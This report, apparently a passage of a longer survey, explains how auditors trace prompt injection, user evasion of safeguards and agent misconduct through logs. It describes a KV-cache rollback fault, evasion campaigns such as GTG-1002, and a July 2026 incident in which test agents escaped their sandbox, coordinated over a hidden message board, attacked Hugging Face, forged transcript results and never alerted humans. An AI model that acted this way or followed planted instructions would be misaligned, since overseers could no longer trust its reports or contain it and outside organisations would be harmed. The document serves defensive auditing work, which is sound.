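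### Rollbacks that leave something behind

When an agent goes wrong, the operator may restore an earlier state. Removing turns from the transcript does not recall an email or undo a change to a file, so the harness has to restore each store separately. Even then, the server may hold turns that people think were deleted.

In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied applications that reuse a session's KV cache for speed. An agent read content that named an unauthorised recipient, and the application then rejected that part of the conversation and deleted it from the transcript. For the final decision, the researchers gave the model identical new text, with the server either reusing the old cache or building a fresh one from the surviving transcript.

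The old cache changed the models' decision in 25 of 63 cases, and they sent sensitive material to the unauthorised recipient. With the fresh cache, this never happened. The cases were nine variations run on each of seven open-weight models. Two models failed all nine and three failed none, so the proportion of 25 in 63 depends on which models the researchers chose. The comparison between caches is more convincing because nothing else changed.

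In all 63 cases, the rejected text was absent from the request the application sent, so even an accurate prompt log would have shown a clean prompt followed by an action with no apparent cause. The same thing happened when Zhang and Yang used the rollback feature of LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. LangGraph correctly restored its own transcript but had no control over the server's cache.

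The fault affects only systems that tie a cache to a session and keep it after a rollback. It does not affect caches that reuse earlier computation only when a request contains the same text. Shah and Kathrotia could not tell which kind commercial providers use. Where a provider hides its cache, they have the harness record this and resend the conversation without relying on the server's stored state.

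Persistent memory needs its own form of rollback. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a complete snapshot of an agent's memory at every write, together with the time, the type of change and a short description. An auditor can open the memory as it was on a given day and find the write at which a suspicious entry first appeared. But the descriptions have no field for the content's source or trust level, so an auditor would also need the records that Shah and Kathrotia propose.

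A ChronoMem rollback can also destroy evidence because it deletes the versions after the restored one. An investigator of a poisoned memory most wants to see those versions, so someone should copy them before the rollback. The system updates any external search index on a best-effort basis, so an auditor should check that the index no longer returns the removed entries. ChronoMem does not attempt to undo effects outside the memory.

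Users can ask ChronoMem in plain language to undo something, but it picked the right version for only 20.5% of requests in one set of tests and 33.4% in another, so an investigator should specify the version by its identifier. Restoring the snapshot still works much better than telling the agent to disregard what it learned later. In one comparison using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answers scored 36.1% for consistency with the earlier state after a rollback and 2.3% after an instruction alone.

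### A five-step failure, traced backward

Shah and Kathrotia combine these faults in a single example. The details about Dana below are invented, but the steps are theirs.

1. The email agent reads a supplier's page, which contains an instruction to send all contracts to an outside address.
2. The page is so long that it triggers compaction. The summary loses Dana's rule that the agent must ask her before saving anything from the web.
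3. The agent saves the instruction in persistent memory.
4. A week later Dana asks it to file a new contract. The harness recalls the saved entry, and the agent emails the contract to the outside address.
5. The operator notices and restores the agent's workspace, but the server keeps the KV cache from the session.

The auditor starts with the email. Its action record lists the recipient, the permission the agent used and the identifiers of the inputs behind the call. One of those inputs is a memory, and the context assembly record shows that the harness loaded it at the start of the session. Dana did not mention an outside address in the request, so the auditor examines the memory next.

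The record of the memory write identifies the session a week earlier and a particular piece of text. The observation record for that text lists the supplier's page as the source and marks it as untrusted. Together, these records connect the page to the email across two sessions that might otherwise have looked unrelated.

The auditor then asks why the agent saved the instruction when Dana had told it to ask first. The compaction record lists her rule among the constraints before the summary but not after it, and the timestamps show that the agent saved the instruction after the summary. Losing the rule probably contributed, but it may not have been decisive, since agents in the inbox experiment sometimes broke a rule that the summary had kept.

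Last, the auditor checks the recovery. The rollback record identifies the restored workspace but no fresh cache, so the operator can't assume that the next action in that session will be safe. The poisoned memory may also still be in place, because restoring the workspace does not revert persistent memory. The contract has already left the company, and the record should list this as an effect the rollback could not undo.

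Researchers have measured each of these faults separately. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that no common benchmark yet covers the whole chain, so nobody knows how often one fault leads to the next in practice.

### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes all eight kinds of record and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless and included approved use of powerful tools, ordinary compactions and clean rollbacks. The other half contained faults, with 20 runs for each of six types: injected instructions with a false account of their origin, constraints lost in compaction, authority collapse, reuse of an old approval after a rollback, a rollback that left the server's cache in place, and a breach of permissions or trust labels by a second agent.

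They compared their records with a log of tool calls alone and with standard lifecycle spans, which follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. The last column shows how often each method identified the exact step where a run went wrong.

| Records available | Faulty runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged by mistake | Faulty step identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard lifecycle spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
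| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Checks based on the lifecycle spans flagged a larger share of harmless runs than faulty ones. The spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate use of a powerful tool looked suspicious. Checks based on the tool-call log produced no false alarms but missed faults that passed through memory, old approvals or the server's cache.

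The researchers then removed parts of their records. They could identify the faulty step in 48.3% of the faulty runs without the links between pieces of content, 65.0% without the records of approvals and server caches, and 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

These results are less impressive than they look because Shah and Kathrotia injected the kinds of faults that their records were designed to show. In the ablations, the losses amount to 60, 40 and 18 runs, very close to the number of runs in three, two and one of the fault families. Each type of record seems to account for particular families almost completely, as one would expect if the faults and the record format came from the same list. The comparison with lifecycle spans has the same bias, since those spans lack fields needed to show the faults.

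In this trial, the evidence that the model-based check can find a lost constraint comes from only about ten runs. The simpler checks missed ten runs, all with paraphrased constraints, and the full system missed two. There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but that would not be surprising even if the true false-alarm rate were as high as 2.5%.

The test supports the narrower claim that common logs omit information an investigator needs to trace these faults, and that a harness can record it with little overhead. Measuring how well the records work on unfamiliar faults would require a trial in which someone else chose the faults without seeing the format. Shah and Kathrotia say that live systems still need testing. Their design also leaves one gap, because an auditor has no transfer record to check when content moves by a route the harness does not record.

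## How does evasion show up in prompt logs?

Source labels can show that an instruction came from a web page. They are less useful when a user is hiding a purpose, because the labels correctly identify the user as the source. An auditor then has to look for patterns in the text, order and timing of the prompts, but honest work produces most of the same patterns.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, as Chinese and state-sponsored. It had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

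The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as testing whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the software, not the model, kept track of how the tasks fitted together. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it does not say which check caught it or how long the group had been active by then. Much of the published analysis relies on volume and timing. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second, far faster than people could have typed them. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to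 a human reader. The company estimates from such patterns that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently.

An auditor can measure rates and volumes without reading any prompts, but they reveal only automation. The auditor has to read the content to learn what the automation was for, because a company whose agent checks every file in a large code base would produce equally rapid requests and equally lopsided totals.

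The investigation took ten days. Anthropic describes the data as enormous and used Claude extensively to analyse it, but doesn't say how many accounts, conversations or requests it reviewed. The report also contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would let another company search its own logs for the group.

Outsiders can't check several of the conclusions. Anthropic does not present its evidence that a state sponsored the group, or explain how it confirmed the "handful" of successful intrusions. Confirmation matters because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An auditor who counted intrusions from the model's messages would probably count too many. The tool output that the attackers' software returned to the model is better evidence, and a victim's records are better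 still.

### Patterns that honest users share

GTG-1002 combined a split task with a false claim of authority. The table lists these and three other patterns, with the records an auditor needs to detect each one.

| Pattern | Fields | Span of records | Innocent use that looks the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation over many turns | Conversation identifier; order of turns; full text of messages and replies | The whole conversation, and any others that share its memory | A student who begins with general questions and moves on to details |
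| Task split across sessions or accounts | Account, payment and network details; times; instructions and files reused between sessions | Often weeks of records from many accounts | A team that shares templates and an office network |
| Disguised or encoded text | The exact input, before any cleaning or shortening; the reply; output of any tool that decoded the text | Usually one message and its reply | Encoded images and data files in software work; confidential project names |
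| Rewording after refusals | Refused requests as well as answered ones; reason for the refusal; times | The refusal and the account's later sessions | Someone whose harmless question the model refused by mistake |
| False claim of authority | Text of the claim; verified identity; the people or systems the requests concern | All of the account's sessions | A real security tester, doctor or police officer |

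### Escalation and rewording

To detect escalation, Microsoft advises keeping records linked for as long as the system's memory lasts. If an agent remembers earlier conversations, a user can begin a request on Monday and finish it on Friday. A change of identifier between the two days will hide the connection.

Most people learn a subject by moving from the general to the specific, so increasingly narrow questions are not suspicious in themselves. A better test is to write a single request for everything the conversation produced and ask whether the provider would have allowed it. If the answers to twenty chemistry questions add up to a chapter of a school textbook, the questions don't indicate evasion.

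Rewording is easier to date because it begins after a refusal. Google describes an attacker who got help from its Gemini model by presenting a refused request as part of a hacking competition. The attacker then used the same pretext for several weeks while working on phishing and intrusion tools. Someone who read only one of the later conversations might have mistaken the attacker for a hobbyist solving a puzzle. An operator who logs only completed requests has no record of the refusal that makes those conversations look suspicious.

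A user may resubmit a request with only its labels changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic. When Claude objected to the political weighting in a scheme for scoring the station's staff, the operator relabelled the weighting in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Auditors should therefore compare what two requests would achieve as well as how they are worded.

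A very high number of attempts helps distinguish evasion from misunderstanding. One AI developer sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each testing a different way to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which was clearly deliberate. But a person who rephrases a question three times may simply be responding to a mistaken refusal.

### Work split across sessions and accounts

Sometimes evasion isn't visible in any single conversation. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. Anthropic says that the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any exchange. In a few sampled cases, the harm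 appeared in Claude's reasoning, but Claude still replied in character. An auditor would have had to compare the prompts with the apps' advertising to detect the fraud.

Investigators can link separate sessions or accounts by looking for what the operators left unchanged. Some influence operations reused files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Timing can also connect accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. These accounts were collecting Claude's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three earlier distillation campaigns in which the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que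 intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of distillation accounts every week.

Linking accounts can also draw harmless work into an investigation. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a small freelance team that was developing software for armed drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

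The opposite problem arises when many people share one account. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days and would all have had the same identity in the log. Stolen keys (the codes that give software access to a model) are worse because the log shows the victim's identity. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic.

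A second person may be using an account if its language, subject or working hours change abruptly, or if a new contractor has started work in another country. The account's owner can usually confirm whether someone else is using it.

### Disguised text and false authority

Encoded text is common in software work, where people often paste in images, certificates and compressed data. The model's reply can help an auditor tell a disguised request from a data file. If the model answers a question that does not appear in the readable part of the message, the question is probably in the encoded part. This check fails if the harness removed or shortened the encoded text before logging it, as OpenTelemetry's conventions allow.

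People can also disguise a request by choosing vague words. Anthropic describes a researcher who redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to obscure the identity of a bacterial toxin and several viral proteins in progress reports. The instruction is easy to see in a log, but companies with unreleased products give similar ones for good reasons. This case was more worrying because of the subject of the work, which the researcher's other exchanges with Claude revealed.

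Claims of authority are harder still to judge, since a real tester and an impostor may write the same sentence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. Ordinary users often assign models roles too, so an auditor should give this little weight. A claim about the user deserves more attention because it can be false. The auditor can check whether a verified company holds the account, whether its sessions are consistent with each other, and whether it has a contract with the owner of each target system agreeing to a test, as a genuine firm should.

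Most matches will still be innocent. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search covered only institutions the company already distrusted, so a search of all users, which would need automation, should turn up an even higher proportion of harmless work.

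### The point where an agent changes direction

In indirect prompt injection the user is honest, and the auditor is looking for the point at which the agent began to follow someone else. Microsoft says that logs of prompts and replies can reveal the exact moment. An auditor can find it by working through the run in order:

1. Write down what the user asked for, including later corrections.
2. Find the first reply in which the model plans or requests something that the task does not need.
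3. List everything that entered the prompt between the last reply that served the task and this one.
4. Search that material for an instruction, or a detail such as an address, that matches the unexpected step.
5. If nothing matches, search earlier material in the same way, and continue in the memory log if the text came from a saved memory.

In the invented record of the email run, Dana asked for a supplier's opening hours. The first reply that departs from this task is the email model's request to send the contracts. The new material before that request is the research agent's reply, which contains the outside address. The research agent might pass this test, since it returned the hours it was supposed to find, along with the hidden text.

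An agent that carries out a planted task can also complete the user's task, so its final message may look right. Users also often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the installation steps in a README. The auditor therefore has to check whether the user's request covered the action. A request to install software, for example, covers installing the packages listed in the README but not uploading the user's passwords.

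The evidence of an attack can be divided between companies. In a real case that Anthropic describes, a criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained the vendor's keys to several AI services. Similar attacks on roughly thirty AI companies then came from the same infrastructure in about four days. The change of direction caused by the planted instructions would appear in the vendor's prompt logs. A model provider examining the attacker's later requests would see the vendor's keys but couldn't tell from those requests how the attacker got them.

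An auditor can follow these steps only if the harness attaches a reliable source label to each piece of text. Because the harness runs the call that fetches a web page, it can record where the page's text came from before the model processes it. The source can't be inferred from the text itself, as the replay by Kekatos and colleagues showed, and a planted instruction can even imitate the format of a genuine label. The label therefore belongs in a separate field that neither the content nor the model can alter.

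Even a correct label shows only which channel the text came through, not who wrote it. If Dana copies a paragraph from a web page into her message, the harness will label it "user", and any instruction hidden in the paragraph will look like hers.

### What operators put in their work reports

OpenAI has found comparable campaigns in its own records, several of them through office paperwork. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. From the evidence it gathered, OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. A filter for harmful requests alone could easily have missed the editing requests,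 because editing is among the most ordinary uses of a chatbot.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group of accounts that used ChatGPT to polish work reports. The reports described how the operators tried to keep their social media accounts credible and what they understood about the platforms' detection systems. Anthropic found something similar in the records of a Russia-based buyer of restricted goods. The buyer's requests for quotes and supplier searches were "individually mundane", but they also used Claude to write briefings that explicitly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

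Internal reports in prompt logs explain a purpose that other prompts conceal, but the people who write them have reasons to exaggerate. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI used internal reports to identify a front organisation aimed at Latin America, but could not corroborate all the activity they described. The operators had asked the model to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had investigated, so the scale of its review is unclear, as in the GTG-1002 case.

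### Prompts that the auditor never sees

Short retention periods most hinder the detection of patterns that develop slowly. If an operator deletes prompts after 30 days, an auditor who finds a suspicious pretext in its sixth week of use can no longer see the refusal that came before it. Some customers have zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider keeps none of their prompts. Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists in unsupported regions had used such a service to hide content. Some of the evidence came from accounts outside that arrangement, through which the platform's developers had also used Claude.

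The same developers built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Once it worked, those requests no longer reached Claude, so its logs would show fewer refusals, which might look like better behaviour. Operators also commonly divide work between providers when no model has refused. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that in the cases OpenAI discovered, the operators typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plans. OpenAI's log would then contain the plan but not the attack, which might appear only as technical requests in another provider's log.

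Other prompts never reach a commercial provider. A China-based developer of electronic warfare software used Claude but also ran a model on an internal network. In the radio station case, reused templates indicated that the operator had done most of the planning offline, before sending any prompt.

Published cases are also a poor guide to how much evasion auditors miss. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had identified, not typical misuse. It found the radio operation after a tip from outside researchers, so even that case is not evidence that searching the prompt logs alone would have uncovered the operation.

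## How does evasion show up in action logs?

When an agent contacts a website or changes a file, the affected system may keep its own record that an auditor can compare with the agent's log. The main signs of evasion are actions outside the task, a new route tried after a refusal, unexpected outbound traffic, communication through an unapproved channel, gaps in the log, and reported results that do not match the system's actual state. All of these signs appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

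### The July 2026 incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had one target program and instructions to use one particular flaw. To prove the attack worked, the agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data protected by the target. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's research network.

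METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving each other messages in Artifactory. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

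OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Warnings before the attack

Agents started the message board before the July evaluation. They began leaving notes in Artifactory on 12 May, during training, when one of them needed a file it could not find. The table lists the signals that people or monitoring tools at OpenAI detected after that.

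| Date (2026) | Signal | Who noticed it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports, which reveals what services are running | A monitoring tool, then the responders who followed up | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
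| 5 July | An unauthorised user and altered settings in Artifactory, found after an outage | A monitoring system, then incident responders | OpenAI replaced Artifactory and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests from Artifactory | A monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate the message board's existence or significance, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

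More detailed logs would probably not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders already knew which evaluation was responsible and what the agents were doing. They seem to have lacked a rule for when such a finding should stop a run. OpenAI has since introduced one for alerts about agents' conduct. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

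### Actions outside the task

An auditor can find actions outside the task by listing what the task permits and searching for tool calls that affect anything else. This is easy in ExploitGym because each agent had permission to attack only one target. A log entry showing an agent using someone else's Hugging Face credentials records an action outside the task, whatever the agent's purpose.

METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and found that agents often stated that the work was unintended. It found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

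Impossible tasks are a good place to start looking for evasion. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents. After a long search for a solution, it tried to break through Artifactory to reach them. OpenAI found a similar pattern in ExploitGym. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join the board.

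An auditor with limited time could therefore begin with long runs on tasks that no model has solved. Neither a long run nor an unsolved task is evidence of misconduct by itself. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most of them never appeared on the main board.

### A new route after a refusal

On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it returned errors. About 35 hours later, an agent succeeded. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from the internet, and the agent then reached it through Artifactory. As with refused prompts, an auditor can see this pattern only if the log includes failed requests.

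Ordinary software also retries when something fails, so the auditor has to check whether the agent's second route gave it something that the refusal was meant to prevent. An agent that cannot download a permitted package from one server may legitimately get it from another, but using a package store to gain blocked internet access is evasion.

Logs need to record why a request was refused, because "server busy" and "destination forbidden" are both errors, but an agent that works around the second is overriding a decision. Hugging Face's systems turned agents away because they appeared to be bots, and METR found agents looking for connections that would seem less suspicious. In that case, the refusal was in one organisation's log and the agent's response was in another's.

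### Outbound traffic and unapproved channels

Agents were supposed to contact Artifactory, so a program that only compared destinations with an approved list would have found nothing wrong with much of their traffic. METR obtained a copy of the part of Artifactory that served as the main message board, which contained about 20 million entries. Of these, 1.2 million began with the marker that agents used for messages. Most of these marked entries were fragments of files. With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR examined a sample of the remaining entries and judged that fewer than 5% looked like legitimate use of the package store. This figure is rough because GPT-5.6 Sol chose the sample, but someone who had opened this part of the store and looked at its content would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

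The volume of activity was also unusual. The agents' requests overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, which revealed the administrator-level break-in. After the rebuild, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the new board. An alert for sudden growth in entries could have caught this.

Working out who had sent what was harder. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had used the same Artifactory credential before 5 July, so the credential alone could not identify an agent. On the later board, agents chose their own names, and anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 agents began publishing keys for signing their messages. METR could trace almost any message to its writer, but only once it had a nearly complete set of transcripts to search.

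Collecting the main board missed some of the agents' communication. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unapproved communication that passed through Artifactory, but METR also found agents exchanging files through outside services and Hugging Face's own datasets. An auditor who finds one unapproved channel should search the transcripts for others, since the agents may have mentioned them.

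The agents did not report any of this to people. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One agent saw a private key in a log and called for containment, but it posted the call to the message board.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security data, and correlating several signals exposed the attack. The correlation mattered because a single odd request may mean little to a company that handles datasets uploaded by strangers.

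In *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, Hugging Face later counted 17,613 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. These actions come only partly from Hugging Face's own logs, although people often describe them as coming from there. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed them from logs the agent had left on a third party's code sandbox. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* says that the reconstruction combined those logs with Hugging Face's own. The agents had broken into the sandbox and used it as a base, which explains why the record begins on 9 July, two days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems.

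The count also covers only the actions that investigators could recover, and an agent that reached Hugging Face by another route might have left fewer traces. The count is not comparable with METR's figure of more than 70,000, which counts messages and files that agents sent each other.

Hugging Face also used language models to analyse the records. The models put the events in order, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from activity meant to mislead. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* reports that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the credentials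 in the logs from leaving the company. An organisation that expects to analyse such logs should test in advance whether its chosen model will process them.

To an outside observer, the work of hundreds of agents could look like the work of one. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), refers to a single agent and concludes that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' recorded reasoning, reached a somewhat different view after having a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the test was scored, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Scoring was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%. The two motives often overlapped, and METR did not check the classifications closely. The same download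 of a private dataset would fit either motive, so an investigator with only the action log could not have told which one was behind it.

Neither company identified the source of the attack from its own records alone. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored with an outside service. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account. These three matching details connected two separate investigations, so it is useful to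 log exact credential identifiers, addresses and account names, with the secrets themselves removed.

The agents also left evidence in public. The analysis published by SC Media describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools, command output and stolen files. Outside analysts listed 544 objects there and retrieved 510, but the uploads covered less than nine hours of an attack that lasted more than four days. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, also relies on public evidence. It reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove traces of their work. Public evidence is useful because neither company selected it, but it includes only what the agents happened to leave in public.

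### Gaps in the sequence

Most of the transcripts METR examined were incomplete. The agents' containers sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcript, and some transcripts stopped too early. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board.

METR found the gaps by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93. For another six, it found a likely writer, or a script that the writer had probably left running, but not the action. It could not explain the last one. Three of the six messages appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the writer's transcript ended. Two came from a single agent whose activity had been lost in a reset. That agent later noticed messages on the board that it did not remember sending.

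Comparing those transcripts with the board revealed gaps that might not have been noticeable from the transcripts alone. Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase evidence. METR saw no sign that they succeeded by 13 July, but notes that a successful attempt might have erased its own traces.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so METR could not tell at first whether an agent had read a message before or after it acted. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by checking a clock, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test also overrepresented stretches of a run with many known times. An auditor could rely on such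 estimates to tell roughly when in the day an action happened, but they may put two events a minute apart in the wrong order.

A large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. A record of what ended each run, and on whose instruction, would have shown whether this was the cause.

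### False results in the transcripts

Some agents made the transcript show a command or a result that did not match what had really happened. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, the figure that press reports usually give. OpenAI had selected these transcripts because the agents had used the message board or shown other signs of involvement, so the figure does not apply to OpenAI's agents in general. The true share within the selected group is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board.

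All the false entries that METR found were small tests, and most were easy to recognise. In one transcript, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST", so a reader could see from the transcript alone that something was wrong. In another test, the command should have created a file and printed a certain output, but the file did not exist and the output was false. If the false output had looked normal, an auditor could have detected the problem only by checking whether the file existed.

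The agents' preparations remained visible in their transcripts. An auditor who finds such preparations in a run should stop relying on any result recorded afterward unless another system confirms it. METR looked for subtler or larger deceptions and found none, but cannot rule them out. It argues that if agents had gone as far as erasing all evidence, it would have expected to see some cases of moderate severity, but it saw only small tests.

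As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to deceive a program, and they seldom wrote about deceiving people. Many believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the flag in the permitted way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50% under looser criteria. The intended audience matters more for judging the agent than for judging the log, because a false entry misleads whoever reads it.

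Agents also edited and deleted log files that they could reach inside their containers. This didn't affect METR's transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded, and METR found no agent that had changed an earlier entry. Storing the main record beyond the agents' reach protected existing entries here, but it could not prevent a false result from being recorded in the first place.

METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may mean that its graders and monitors could still tell what had happened. Neither report explains the difference, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. METR's claim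 is easier to assess because METR gives a count and quotes specific entries, whereas OpenAI does not say which attempts it examined.

Agents could also mislead without falsifying any result. One used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. A log would contain both the description and the change, but a reviewer who skimmed the descriptions would probably have missed the malicious change. A model that METR used to summarise the transcript also failed to make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

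### The investigators' access

The three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model that had carried out most of the attack.

The quality of the investigators' evidence changed a great deal between visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check found that these contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying results.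 If they had stopped after the first visit, their report would not have mentioned false records.

The amount of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch it lying but is not confident that investigators would have noticed if the model had lied.

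The terms of the investigation are open to objection. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. As a result, no independent investigator has examined the signal of late May or the decision of 27 June, and OpenAI has given the only account of why it continued the evaluation.

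OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. It limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and withheld details of the container resets. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, as they would in any investigation of confidential records.

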